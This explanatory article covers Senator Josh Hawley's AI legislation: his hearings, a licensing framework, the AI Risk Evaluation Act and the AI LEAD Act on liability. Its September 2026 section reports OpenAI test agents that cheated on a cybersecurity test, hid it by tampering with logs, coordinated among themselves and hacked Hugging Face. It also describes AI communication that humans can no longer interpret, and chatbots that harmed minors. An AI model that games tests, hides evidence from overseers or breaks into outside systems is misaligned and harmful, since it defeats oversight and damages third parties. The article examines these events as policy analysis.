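# Senator Josh Hawley's push for AI liability, licensing and risk evaluation laws

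## Hawley's position in the Senate, his case for regulating AI and his hearings

Josh Hawley, a Republican and former Missouri attorney general, has represented the state in the US Senate since January 2019. Since 2023 he has sought federal laws that would require government testing of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before release and make the companies behind it liable for the harm it causes. He has worked on these bills mostly with Democrats. President Donald Trump and the Republican leaders of Congress have resisted strict federal rules on AI, mainly arguing that they would cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

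### Committees and the passage of a bill

The Senate does much of its work in committees, which hold hearings and revise bills before the full chamber votes. Members of the majority party chair every committee and subcommittee, and the senior member from the other party is called the ranking member. In 2023, when Democrats held the majority, Hawley was ranking member of the Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it.

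When Republicans took over the Senate in January 2025, Hawley became chairman of two other subcommittees. One is the Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. The other is part of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs and covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Neither has an obvious connection to AI policy, but a chairman has wide freedom to choose a hearing's subject and witnesses, and Hawley has used both subcommittees to question AI companies and their critics.

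A senator who wants to change the law must introduce a bill, because a hearing cannot do so. The bill goes to the committee responsible for its subject, and most bills get no further. The committee can amend the bill and send it to the full Senate, or never take it up. Most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes on the Senate floor (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), so a party with a narrow majority cannot pass much alone. The House of Representatives must then pass the same text and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of both chambers override his veto. Any bill that has not passed when the current two-year Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses. Its sponsors may reintroduce it in the next Congress, but they must start from the beginning.

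### How his argument has changed

In July 2023 Hawley listed his priorities for AI legislation as "workers; kids; consumers; and national security". His opening statement that day, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), focused much more on companies than on machines. He said the "true nightmare" would be a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and acted as governments unto themselves. Google, Microsoft and Meta, which Congress had talked for years about regulating over social media, were now also the powers behind AI, he said, and he had no interest in their profits. He did not mention human extinction or devices that resist being turned off, both of which Blumenthal had raised just before him.

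Hawley favors lawsuits because he distrusts large companies. He argued that rights on paper are worthless if Americans "can't get into court to enforce them". At the same hearing, Blumenthal added that regulatory agencies often fall under the influence of the industries they oversee, and that a private right of action, which lets individuals sue under a law, is a check on that. The two senators have always wanted both lawsuits and regulators.

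Hawley made harm to children his most prominent argument for regulating AI in 2025, after reports that chatbots had held sexualised conversations with minors. "There is nothing they will not do for profit and for power," he said of the companies that September, according to a release from his office. He also continued to raise the effects on workers and consumers. On 4 August 2026 he chaired a hearing on surveillance pricing, the use of people's personal data to decide what to charge them. He opened by asking "whose betterment" the AI transformation of the economy would serve, according to his office's *ICYMI* (2026).

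Loss of human control became a prominent part of his argument only in September 2026. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first reported by Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hawley cited three researchers at the rival developer Anthropic who, he wrote, had publicly put the chance that AI kills all human beings within a decade at more than 10%. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that at a hearing three weeks later, Hawley was unsure that AI would go as far as extinction but deeply concerned about cyberattacks by AI agents. (An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers with little human direction.) This is a real change from 2023, though a smaller one than the letter alone would suggest. He now takes seriously a danger that he had left to Blumenthal, but he still describes it as the fault of companies that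 build recklessly and expect others to bear the consequences.

### The Judiciary hearings of 2023

The first of the three hearings, on 16 May 2023, came six months after the release of ChatGPT. The witnesses were Altman, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Hawley spoke of consequences for "elections, jobs, and security" and called the hearing a first step towards understanding what Congress should do (Fortune, 2023). Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", IBM's term for rules on particular uses of AI. Altman went further and supported licensing, under which a company needs a permit from a public body to build or release a product. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, highlighted his support for licensing in their response the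 next day (CNAS, 2023).

Within weeks Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal shield that protects social media platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. Blumenthal said at the next hearing that the idea had come from witnesses.

That hearing took place on 25 July 2023, with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. All three asked for regulation:

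- Amodei warned that within two to three years AI might be able to fill in the missing steps in making biological weapons. He wanted new models to pass safety tests, including tests by government experts, before any public release.
- Bengio called for licences, independent audits and limits on who has access to powerful systems.
- Russell supported licensing and a national agency. He also proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves, and the recall of systems that break the rules.

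Hawley used his first round of questions to ask about the ownership of Anthropic, Amodei's company. He cited press reports that Google had invested $300 million for a stake of at least 10%, which Amodei said sounded "broadly correct". Amodei added that Google controlled no board seats and that the relationship mainly concerned computer hardware. Hawley then asked whether Google planned to build Anthropic's model, Claude, into its search engine. Amodei replied that this was not happening at the time and that he could not speak for the future. When Amodei described how Anthropic trains Claude on written principles, including one against producing misinformation, Hawley asked whether the company also told the model "not to help massive companies make a profit".

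Hawley's question rested on an argument that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology. A company that makes its money from advertising, he said, would see nothing wrong in holding users' attention by any available means. On this view, a developer's internal safety work, however sincere, cannot replace outside rules. Hawley also entered into the record a *Wall Street Journal* article on the toll that cleaning up ChatGPT had taken on workers.

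In September 2023, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal published the 2023 framework, a one-page outline that called for licensing and legal liability. Their third hearing, "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence", followed on 12 September. Blumenthal's office (2023) announced as witnesses Microsoft's president Brad Smith, Nvidia's chief scientist William Dally and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. "Uncontrollable general AI is science fiction," Dally said, according to PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI*. He added that no single country or company controlled a chokepoint in its development. His second point is a bigger problem for a licensing scheme, because a national licence binds only developers within that country's jurisdiction.

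### Parents and chatbots, September 2025

Hawley chaired his next major AI hearing, which the Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism held on 16 September 2025. The witnesses were parents whose children had come to harm after long use of chatbots, AI safety experts and psychologists. One mother, testifying as "Jane Doe", said her son had downloaded the chatbot app Character.AI, which the app store rated as suitable from the age of 12. She said that within months he had daily panic attacks and homicidal thoughts, lost 20 pounds, and cut his arm open with a knife in front of her and his siblings. Hawley's office reproduced her testimony in *ICYMI* (2025).

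Such testimony cannot establish how often chatbots injure children, or how much of one boy's decline a chatbot caused. Hawley drew the narrower conclusion that parents in her position should be able to have a jury decide that question. He said in closing that until the companies face a jury, "they are not going to change their ways".

Hawley had opened an investigation of Meta the month before, over reports that its chatbots engaged children in "romantic" and "sensual" exchanges. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined to testify. In the weeks after the hearing, Hawley became a sponsor of the AI LEAD Act, on product liability for AI systems, and the GUARD Act, on chatbots and minors.

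### Rogue agents, September 2026

During 2026 AI companies disclosed several cases in which their most advanced models had hacked into outside systems, including government websites. The July hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, dominated Hawley's next hearing. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organisation METR, told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their cybersecurity skills. He said about 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Painter testified that the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, in part by interfering with logs. He described the attack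 on Hugging Face as an offshoot of that larger effort.

Hawley opened an investigation with his letter to Altman, dated 9 September according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack By Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The letter contained 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October. Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not taken more drastic action once its researchers knew the agents were out of control, and he complained that the company had redacted important details from its published report. An OpenAI spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report on what it had learned, which does not answer the complaint about redactions.

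Hawley's Homeland Security subcommittee held the hearing on 30 September 2026. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists five witnesses: Painter; Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research; the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm; Kurt Gaudette of the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

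Hawley said he had invited Altman to the hearing and that Altman had declined. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the invitation had arrived only on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The short notice may explain Altman's absence, but nobody from the company answered questions in public about the incident under discussion.

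Hawley pressed the panel on who should pay. An agent is a product, he argued, and if a recklessly made product crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank, its makers should be responsible. He gave the layman's version as "if you break it, you pay for it". Ohm's testimony dealt with how far existing law already allows this. The technical witnesses were more concerned with preventing the damage:

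- Hobbhahn wanted independent researchers to have the access of employees throughout a model's development. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked him how far off AI systems were from communicating in ways that humans could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," he answered, meaning that researchers had already seen it.
- Kokotajlo asked Congress to make companies disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they devote to research on keeping AI under control.
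- Gaudette thought that AI was speeding up attacks on industrial systems more than inventing new ones. In his example, an attacker used AI to try thousands of passwords on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed because the utility had changed its default credentials.

The other Republicans on the subcommittee mostly stayed closer to the president. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that America had to remain competitive in AI. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst of Iowa. Ashley Moody of Florida asked about fraud, harm to children and the reporting of incidents. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared Scott's and Ernst's worry about China, but Gallego did not. He argued that a government that restricts the internet and social media as severely as Beijing does would hardly let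 rogue agents loose in its own economy. His point weakens the assumption that China would accept any risk to win, but it leaves open whether Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did.

Around the time of the hearing, Hawley and Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill on hacking by AI agents.

### Opposition from the White House and Republican leaders

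Trump rejects the premise of Hawley's recent hearings. In mid-September 2026 he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also argued that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry and that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The objection to a moratorium applies more to Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who was preparing a bill to pause AI development, than to Hawley, whose bills centre on testing and liability. Johnson and Hawley mainly disagree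 over self-regulation. The obstacle in the Senate was less a matter of principle. Majority Leader John Thune preferred his own bill with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and his deputy, John Barrasso, saw no proposal close to a vote.

On 29 September, the day before the hearing on rogue agents, Trump and Johnson met AI executives at the White House. Several signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which includes voluntary testing and "layers of controls and audits" within each company. Trump called it "morally binding". A moral commitment does not give regulators rules to enforce or injured people new grounds to sue, both of which Hawley wants.

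He was just as wary of the companies' requests for legislation. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that OpenAI had been urging Congress since early September to adopt mandatory national safety requirements. Companies were also lobbying for an exemption from antitrust law, the law against collusion between competitors. Hawley told the hearing that AI executives admit their product is out of control, then immediately deny responsibility for it. He said they would love regulation, "except that they want to write all the regulations".

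### The midterm elections

On 3 November 2026 Democrats gained four seats and won control of the Senate, with a majority of at least 51 to 49, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). Hawley will therefore lose both chairmanships when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. He can still question witnesses, write to companies and introduce bills, and he may become a ranking member again, but a Democrat will decide whether either subcommittee holds another hearing on AI.

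Most Republican senators would lose influence over legislation in the minority. The effect on Hawley is less clear, because his main allies on AI are in the incoming majority and he did his 2023 work from the minority, alongside a Democratic chairman. Even if all 51 Democrats supported one of his bills, it would still need eight Republicans besides Hawley to reach 60 votes, and then the signature of a president who has called the danger a hoax.

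## Licensing and government testing of advanced AI

Hawley first proposed to control advanced AI through licences. On 7 June 2023, three weeks after the first Judiciary hearing, his office's release *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023) set out five principles. They would let individuals sue over harm from AI models, ban the harvesting of sensitive personal data without consent, set age limits on generative AI, block AI technology from passing to or from China, and create a licensing system. The licensing principle was a single sentence that would require a licence for anyone working on generative AI models, without distinguishing large developers from student projects.

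### The 2023 framework

The 2023 framework, which Hawley published with Blumenthal that September, was more selective. The one-page outline, from Senator Blumenthal's office, has five parts:

- licensing by an independent oversight body;
- legal accountability for harm, through that body and through private lawsuits;
- export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries;
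- transparency, including disclosures about training data and a notice to people who are dealing with an AI system;
- protection of consumers and children, including human review of important decisions that an AI system makes.

The licensing part would require developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" and of models for high-risk uses to register with the oversight body. The senators gave GPT-4 and facial recognition as examples. To hold a licence, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (control over the data that goes into a model) and reporting adverse incidents.

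The oversight body could audit companies that applied for licences. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and the senators suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside it. It would also report on AI's effects on the economy, including employment, and keep a public database of models and incidents. Its staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, because the senators feared that people moving back and forth between the regulator and the industry would lead the regulator to serve the companies.

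The senators left the hardest choices for a later bill. They cited GPT-4 as an example but set no threshold, so the developer of a somewhat weaker model could not tell whether it needed a licence. They did not name the oversight body, say how Congress would pay for it, or list the grounds on which it could refuse or withdraw a licence. They also used "register" and "license" almost interchangeably, although a licensing body can refuse permission and a register only records who is building what.

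Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that lawmakers must define the key elements of safety, responsibility and harm before anyone can license AI companies properly. It offered its work on a database of AI incidents as a starting point. Without such definitions, an official could check whether a company had a risk management programme but not whether the programme was any good. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, endorsed licences for models like GPT-4 in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) and quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who called the framework "a strong and positive step". Microsoft can absorb the cost of a licence more easily than its smaller rivals can, which makes Smith's support weaker evidence for the framework.

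CSET cited news reports that a full bill would follow, but Hawley and Blumenthal never introduced one to create the licensing body. Two years later, they introduced a bill that starts with testing and defers licensing.

### What the Risk Evaluation Act would require

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, whose stated purpose is to supply Congress with evidence for later regulation.

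The Act covers AI systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. The Secretary may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, so changing the threshold would be nearly as hard as passing a new law.

Three definitions determine what the testers would look for:

- An *adverse AI incident* is one that involves a loss-of-control scenario, scheming behavior, a risk that an adversary will turn the system into a weapon, a threat to critical infrastructure, or "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Attempts count too.
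- A *loss-of-control scenario* is one in which a system acts against its instructions, breaks or alters its rules, exceeds its intended scope, pursues goals its designers did not intend, subverts oversight or shutdown, or is otherwise unpredictable in a way that harms humanity.
- *Scheming behavior* means deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding capabilities and objectives or by trying to subvert oversight.

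These terms are very broad. A coding assistant that edits a file after its user told it not to meets the definition of a loss-of-control scenario, because it has acted against its instructions. This breadth is less alarming because the Act does not impose a fine or a recall for each incident. It only affects what data the programme collects, though the Energy Department would still have to separate trivial failures from serious ones. The clause on labour markets is a different problem because testers cannot observe the erosion of a labour market by examining one model in a laboratory.

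Developers would have to take part in the programme and give the Secretary, on request, the materials needed to run it. These may include the system's code, training data, design details and weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The Act does not require developers to report incidents as they happen, although incident reporting was one of the four programmes in the 2023 framework. The Secretary could ask about an incident, but only after learning of it some other way.

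No one may deploy an advanced system without meeting both duties. Violations carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. The fine also applies to a developer that refuses to cooperate, even if it releases nothing.

The Act bans release by developers who withhold materials or do not take part in the programme, but it contains no safety criteria and no approval step. A developer that cooperates fully may release a model that did badly on every test. Some press reports described a stricter bill. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* said a developer could not release a model until it met "required safety criteria", and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* referred to "testing and approval before deployment". Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* was more accurate, saying that developers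 could not deploy until they complied with the programme's requirements.

However, the Act does not define participation. A Secretary might decide that a developer has not participated until the tests are finished, and the Act sets no deadline for finishing them. The Energy Department could then delay a release for months, even though it has no authority to refuse it.

### Tests, recommendations and nationalization

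The programme would run classified tests to estimate how likely each system is to cause an adverse incident. Its red teams, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, must be about as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies. Their methods of bypassing a model's safeguards must be at least as strong as those they expect in the real world. The programme would give each developer a formal report on the risks found and recommend ways to contain them, but developers would be free to ignore the recommendations.

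The Act also provides for assessments by independent third parties, but only "to the extent feasible", so the Energy Department could lawfully omit them if it found them impractical. Blumenthal described the provision more firmly in a September 2026 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, which his office reproduced in *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*. He wrote that the Act would require "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing".

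The Act returns to licensing in its next stage, a plan for permanent federal oversight that the Secretary must send Congress within 360 days of enactment and update every year. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements that draw on the test results, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously. This order partly meets CSET's objection, since officials would gather evidence about harm before anyone wrote licence conditions. But if the Secretary used the full 90 days to set up the programme, only 270 would remain for testing and writing the plan. Congress would then have to pass another law before any licensing could begin.

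The programme must also advise Congress on artificial superintelligence, which the Act defines as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed humans at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. If superintelligence seems likely to arise, the programme must draw up options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". The Act itself gives the government no power to take over a company. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

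### One model from training to release

Suppose a company plans a model with one trillion active parameters, the weights that the model uses to process each token. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.) The company intends to train it on 17 trillion tokens. A common estimate of the operations needed is six for each parameter and token: two to process the token, and four to work out how the parameters should change. The total is:

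6 × 10¹² parameters × 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations

The model exceeds the threshold by 2%. If the company stopped training at 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 0.96 × 10²⁶ and the Act would not apply.

During training, the model passes the Act's threshold only after about 16.7 trillion tokens, near the end of the run. But the Act's definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of an advanced system, so the company's duties probably begin before training does. The Secretary could ask for its code, data and design, but the company would not need permission to train.

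The company now uses thousands of copies of the system internally to write software and run experiments for its own staff. It must still take part in the programme and hand over what the Secretary requests, including the weights. The ban on deployment does not apply, because the Act defines "deploy" as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody.

The Act's largest gap is that developers could use a model internally before the government tests it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running, and the Act's ban would not have stopped that test. At best, government testers might have examined the model earlier and warned the company. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September (ARI 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked for more examination of models before deployment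 "both internally and externally", and for binding government safety standards. The Act would make developers take part in government testing, but it sets no safety standards. ARI's president, Brad Carson, had nevertheless welcomed it a year earlier as "a serious attempt" at transparency and accountability, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*.

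The ban applies whether the company sells access to the model, lets a few partners try it or publishes the weights for anyone to download, because each gives outsiders access. Once the company has met its two duties, it may release the model whatever the tests found. If it published the weights, another firm that substantially modified the model for commercial use would also become a developer under the Act, with the same duties. The law could therefore cover small firms that could never afford to train such a model.

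### Objections to the Act

Reason argued that the Act would make developers spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products instead of maintaining America's lead in AI. The article quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Hawley answered that national security, civil liberties and labour protections must not "take a back seat to AI". A more specific reply is that the Act contains no veto, and that most AI companies never train a model of this size. A better objection is that the tests could cause open-ended delay, though a deadline would largely prevent that.

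Keeping model weights secret is a more serious problem. Coyle (2025) objected in *S 2938 Introduced* that nothing in the Act stops the Energy Department from sharing what it collects, either on its own initiative or in response to public records requests. Federal law already exempts trade secrets and properly classified information from such requests, so publication is unlikely. Theft is the greater danger, because foreign spies could target the government's copy of the weights as well as the developer's. The Energy Secretary could reduce the risk by testing models on the developers' own computers, but the Act does not require this.

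Coyle also called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. Its sponsors would be unlikely to dispute that prediction, since the bill requires the Secretary to recommend a permanent system. His objection about funding is harder to answer. The Act provides no new money, so the Energy Department would have to pay for expert red teams from its existing budget or wait for Congress to appropriate more. An underfunded programme could delay every release or approve models after superficial tests.

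The Energy Department is a plausible place for classified testing because its national laboratories already do secret weapons work and run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. It has much less experience with civil liberties or competition, both of which appear in the Act's definition of an adverse incident. It also lacks the independence of the body proposed in the 2023 framework, since the president can fire the Energy Secretary at will. The Act also omits the conflict-of-interest rules that the senators considered necessary in 2023.

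The compute threshold will become outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If training became twice as efficient, a company could build a model as capable as the one in the example with about 5 × 10²⁵ operations and avoid the Act. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed that laws on advanced AI cover large developers instead of particular models. Such laws could cover a large company's smaller but dangerous systems and exempt a small firm that modifies a published model. However, a compute threshold lets developers work out before training whether the law will apply, whereas no one knows a model's abilities until it exists. The Act requires the Secretary's plan to account for gains in efficiency, but only Congress could act on that advice.

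The ban could also face a constitutional challenge because it covers publishing open-source systems. Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech, but Vagle (2026) argued in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections either way. The Act has no such protections, though its sponsors could reply that the ban depends on whether a developer cooperates, not on what its model outputs.

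### The executive order of June 2026

While the Act was in committee, the Trump administration arranged its own access to advanced models through an executive order. Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. A May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to outside partners, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final order cut this to 30 days.

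| | Risk Evaluation Act | Executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory, with fines | Voluntary |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Cyber abilities above a classified threshold |
| Who decides which models count | Congress | Director of the National Security Agency |
| Risks examined | Loss of control, weapons, infrastructure, deception, civil liberties and jobs | Mainly cyberattacks |
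| Protection of company secrets | No specific rules | Confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property terms |
| Licensing | Secretary must recommend requirements | Order authorises none |

On paper the order is by far the weaker of the two, but the administration soon went beyond it. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials agreed in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treated the export controls as an implicit threat to every other developer.

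Adam Conner, who wrote the article, repeated the charge in the legal publication Lawfare that October. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. The criticism came from the right as well as from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from Ball's think tank, FAI, described the order as establishing "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

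No published rule requires a permit, so the two episodes are not strictly licensing, but the difference may be small for a developer deciding whether to launch. The administration opposes strict AI regulation, yet in practice it has exercised more control over releases than Hawley's Act would allow, since the Act gives officials no power to hold back a model on the grounds that they consider it dangerous. The Act's advantage is that its duties and penalties would be public. In August, senators asked the administration to explain the standards it uses to restrict models (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, published by Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026).

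### The request for a vote and the bill's status

In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on the Act. According to Solender, they argued that the summer's hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

By then their bill had competitors. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies. The Risk Evaluation Act lacks that blocking power, but the Senate draft would also override state AI laws. In the House, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, were promoting a broader bill called the Frontier Act.

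None of these efforts had much momentum. The bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On the same day, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

The Risk Evaluation Act has two cosponsors, Blumenthal and the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn, who joined in March 2026. Blackburn sits on the Commerce Committee, where the bill is pending, and chairs one of its subcommittees. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her support might be enough to get the bill considered, but said that opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. In June, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no action since the bill was introduced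 and referred to the committee on the same day. The bill was still in committee in early December 2026, less than a month before it was due to lapse.

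## Liability when an AI system does harm

Government testing doesn't help people whom an AI system has already injured. Hawley wants them to be able to sue, partly so that they can be compensated and partly because he expects the threat of large verdicts to make companies more careful. His first liability bill was much narrower than that.

Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023. Section 230 protects websites from liability only for material that someone else provided, and it is uncertain whether a chatbot's answer qualifies. The company's model composes the answer, but it does so in response to a user's prompt and after training on other people's writing. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI. The bill would have settled the question by removing the protection for claims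 over a service's use or provision of generative AI.

In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. If it had passed, an injured person would still have needed another law to sue under.

### Grounds for suing a developer

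The AI LEAD Act would provide one. Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025, the same day as the Risk Evaluation Act. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car in his office's release *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*: parents can sue the maker of the car if it injures their child. U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would treat AI systems as products in the same way. A claimant would have to show that one of the following was more likely than not, and that it caused the harm:

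- the developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system;
- the developer did not take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings;
- the system did not live up to an express warranty, meaning a specific promise or statement about it;
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when it was sold or distributed, even if the user misused it in a foreseeable way.

Harm includes injury, death, property damage, emotional distress, and financial or reputational loss. This is broader than ordinary product liability, which mostly leaves purely financial losses to contract law. The definition of design is also broad, covering the choice of training data, testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. A developer therefore could not escape liability by arguing that nobody had designed its chatbot to encourage self-harm.

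Someone who alleges a defective design must normally prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the system was not reasonably safe without it. With AI this could be expensive, since an expert might have to show that a model trained differently would have behaved better. The Act drops the requirement if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". It also allows a court to infer a defect without identifying it, if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. That rule works well for familiar products such as glass bottles that explode, but courts have little experience of what ordinarily causes a chatbot to go wrong.

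A developer is strictly liable for a dangerous defect, so it must pay even if it took "all possible care". The Act attaches the alternative-design requirement to claims of careless design but does not repeat it for strict liability. Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, adds to the confusion by listing "defective design" separately from claims over "unreasonably dangerous or defective" products. On a literal reading, few claimants would allege carelessness, because strict liability would require less proof. If judges applied the requirement to both kinds of claim, strict liability would add much less to existing law.

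### Deployers, contracts and time limits

A deployer is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies a system, or if it causes the harm by intentionally misusing the system. A modification is substantial only if it changes the system's purpose, function or design and the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it.

A deployer may also be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer, though this is of little help if the developer is bankrupt. If a solvent developer is a party to the case, the court must dismiss a deployer that requests dismissal and has done nothing wrong itself.

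Foreign developers would have to name a US agent to receive legal papers before offering a system in the country. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop those that did not. But naming an agent would not help anyone collect damages from a company whose assets are in China. American deployers may therefore end up paying. For example, a start-up in St Louis that built its product on a Chinese model could be liable for defects that it did not create and could not have found.

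Under the Act, the US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue in federal court. Companies could not use their terms and conditions to waive users' rights, block their access to a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. This seems to cover clauses that force customers into private arbitration, but the Act never mentions arbitration. The Supreme Court has required Congress to be clear when it overrides the federal law that protects such clauses, so companies would probably argue that the clauses are still enforceable.

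Claimants would have four years to sue from the time they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For minors, the four years would not run until they turned 18. The Act would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, as long as the claimant sued afterwards.

### A 15-year-old and a companion chatbot

Suppose a company with 12 employees sells a companion app built on a large developer's model. The company's instructions make the model act as a devoted romantic partner, and the app does not check users' ages. A 15-year-old boy says he is 18, talks to the companion for months, and seriously injures himself after it encourages him to.

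The small company is a deployer of the model and probably also a developer, because it designed and coded the app, which itself meets the Act's definition of an AI system. The boy's lawyers could argue that an age check, or a rule that ended conversations about self-harm, was a reasonable alternative design. His lie about his age would not defeat the claim if the company should have expected teenagers to lie. The company would also have difficulty arguing that the danger was too obvious to need a warning, since the Act presumes that risks are not obvious to users under 18.

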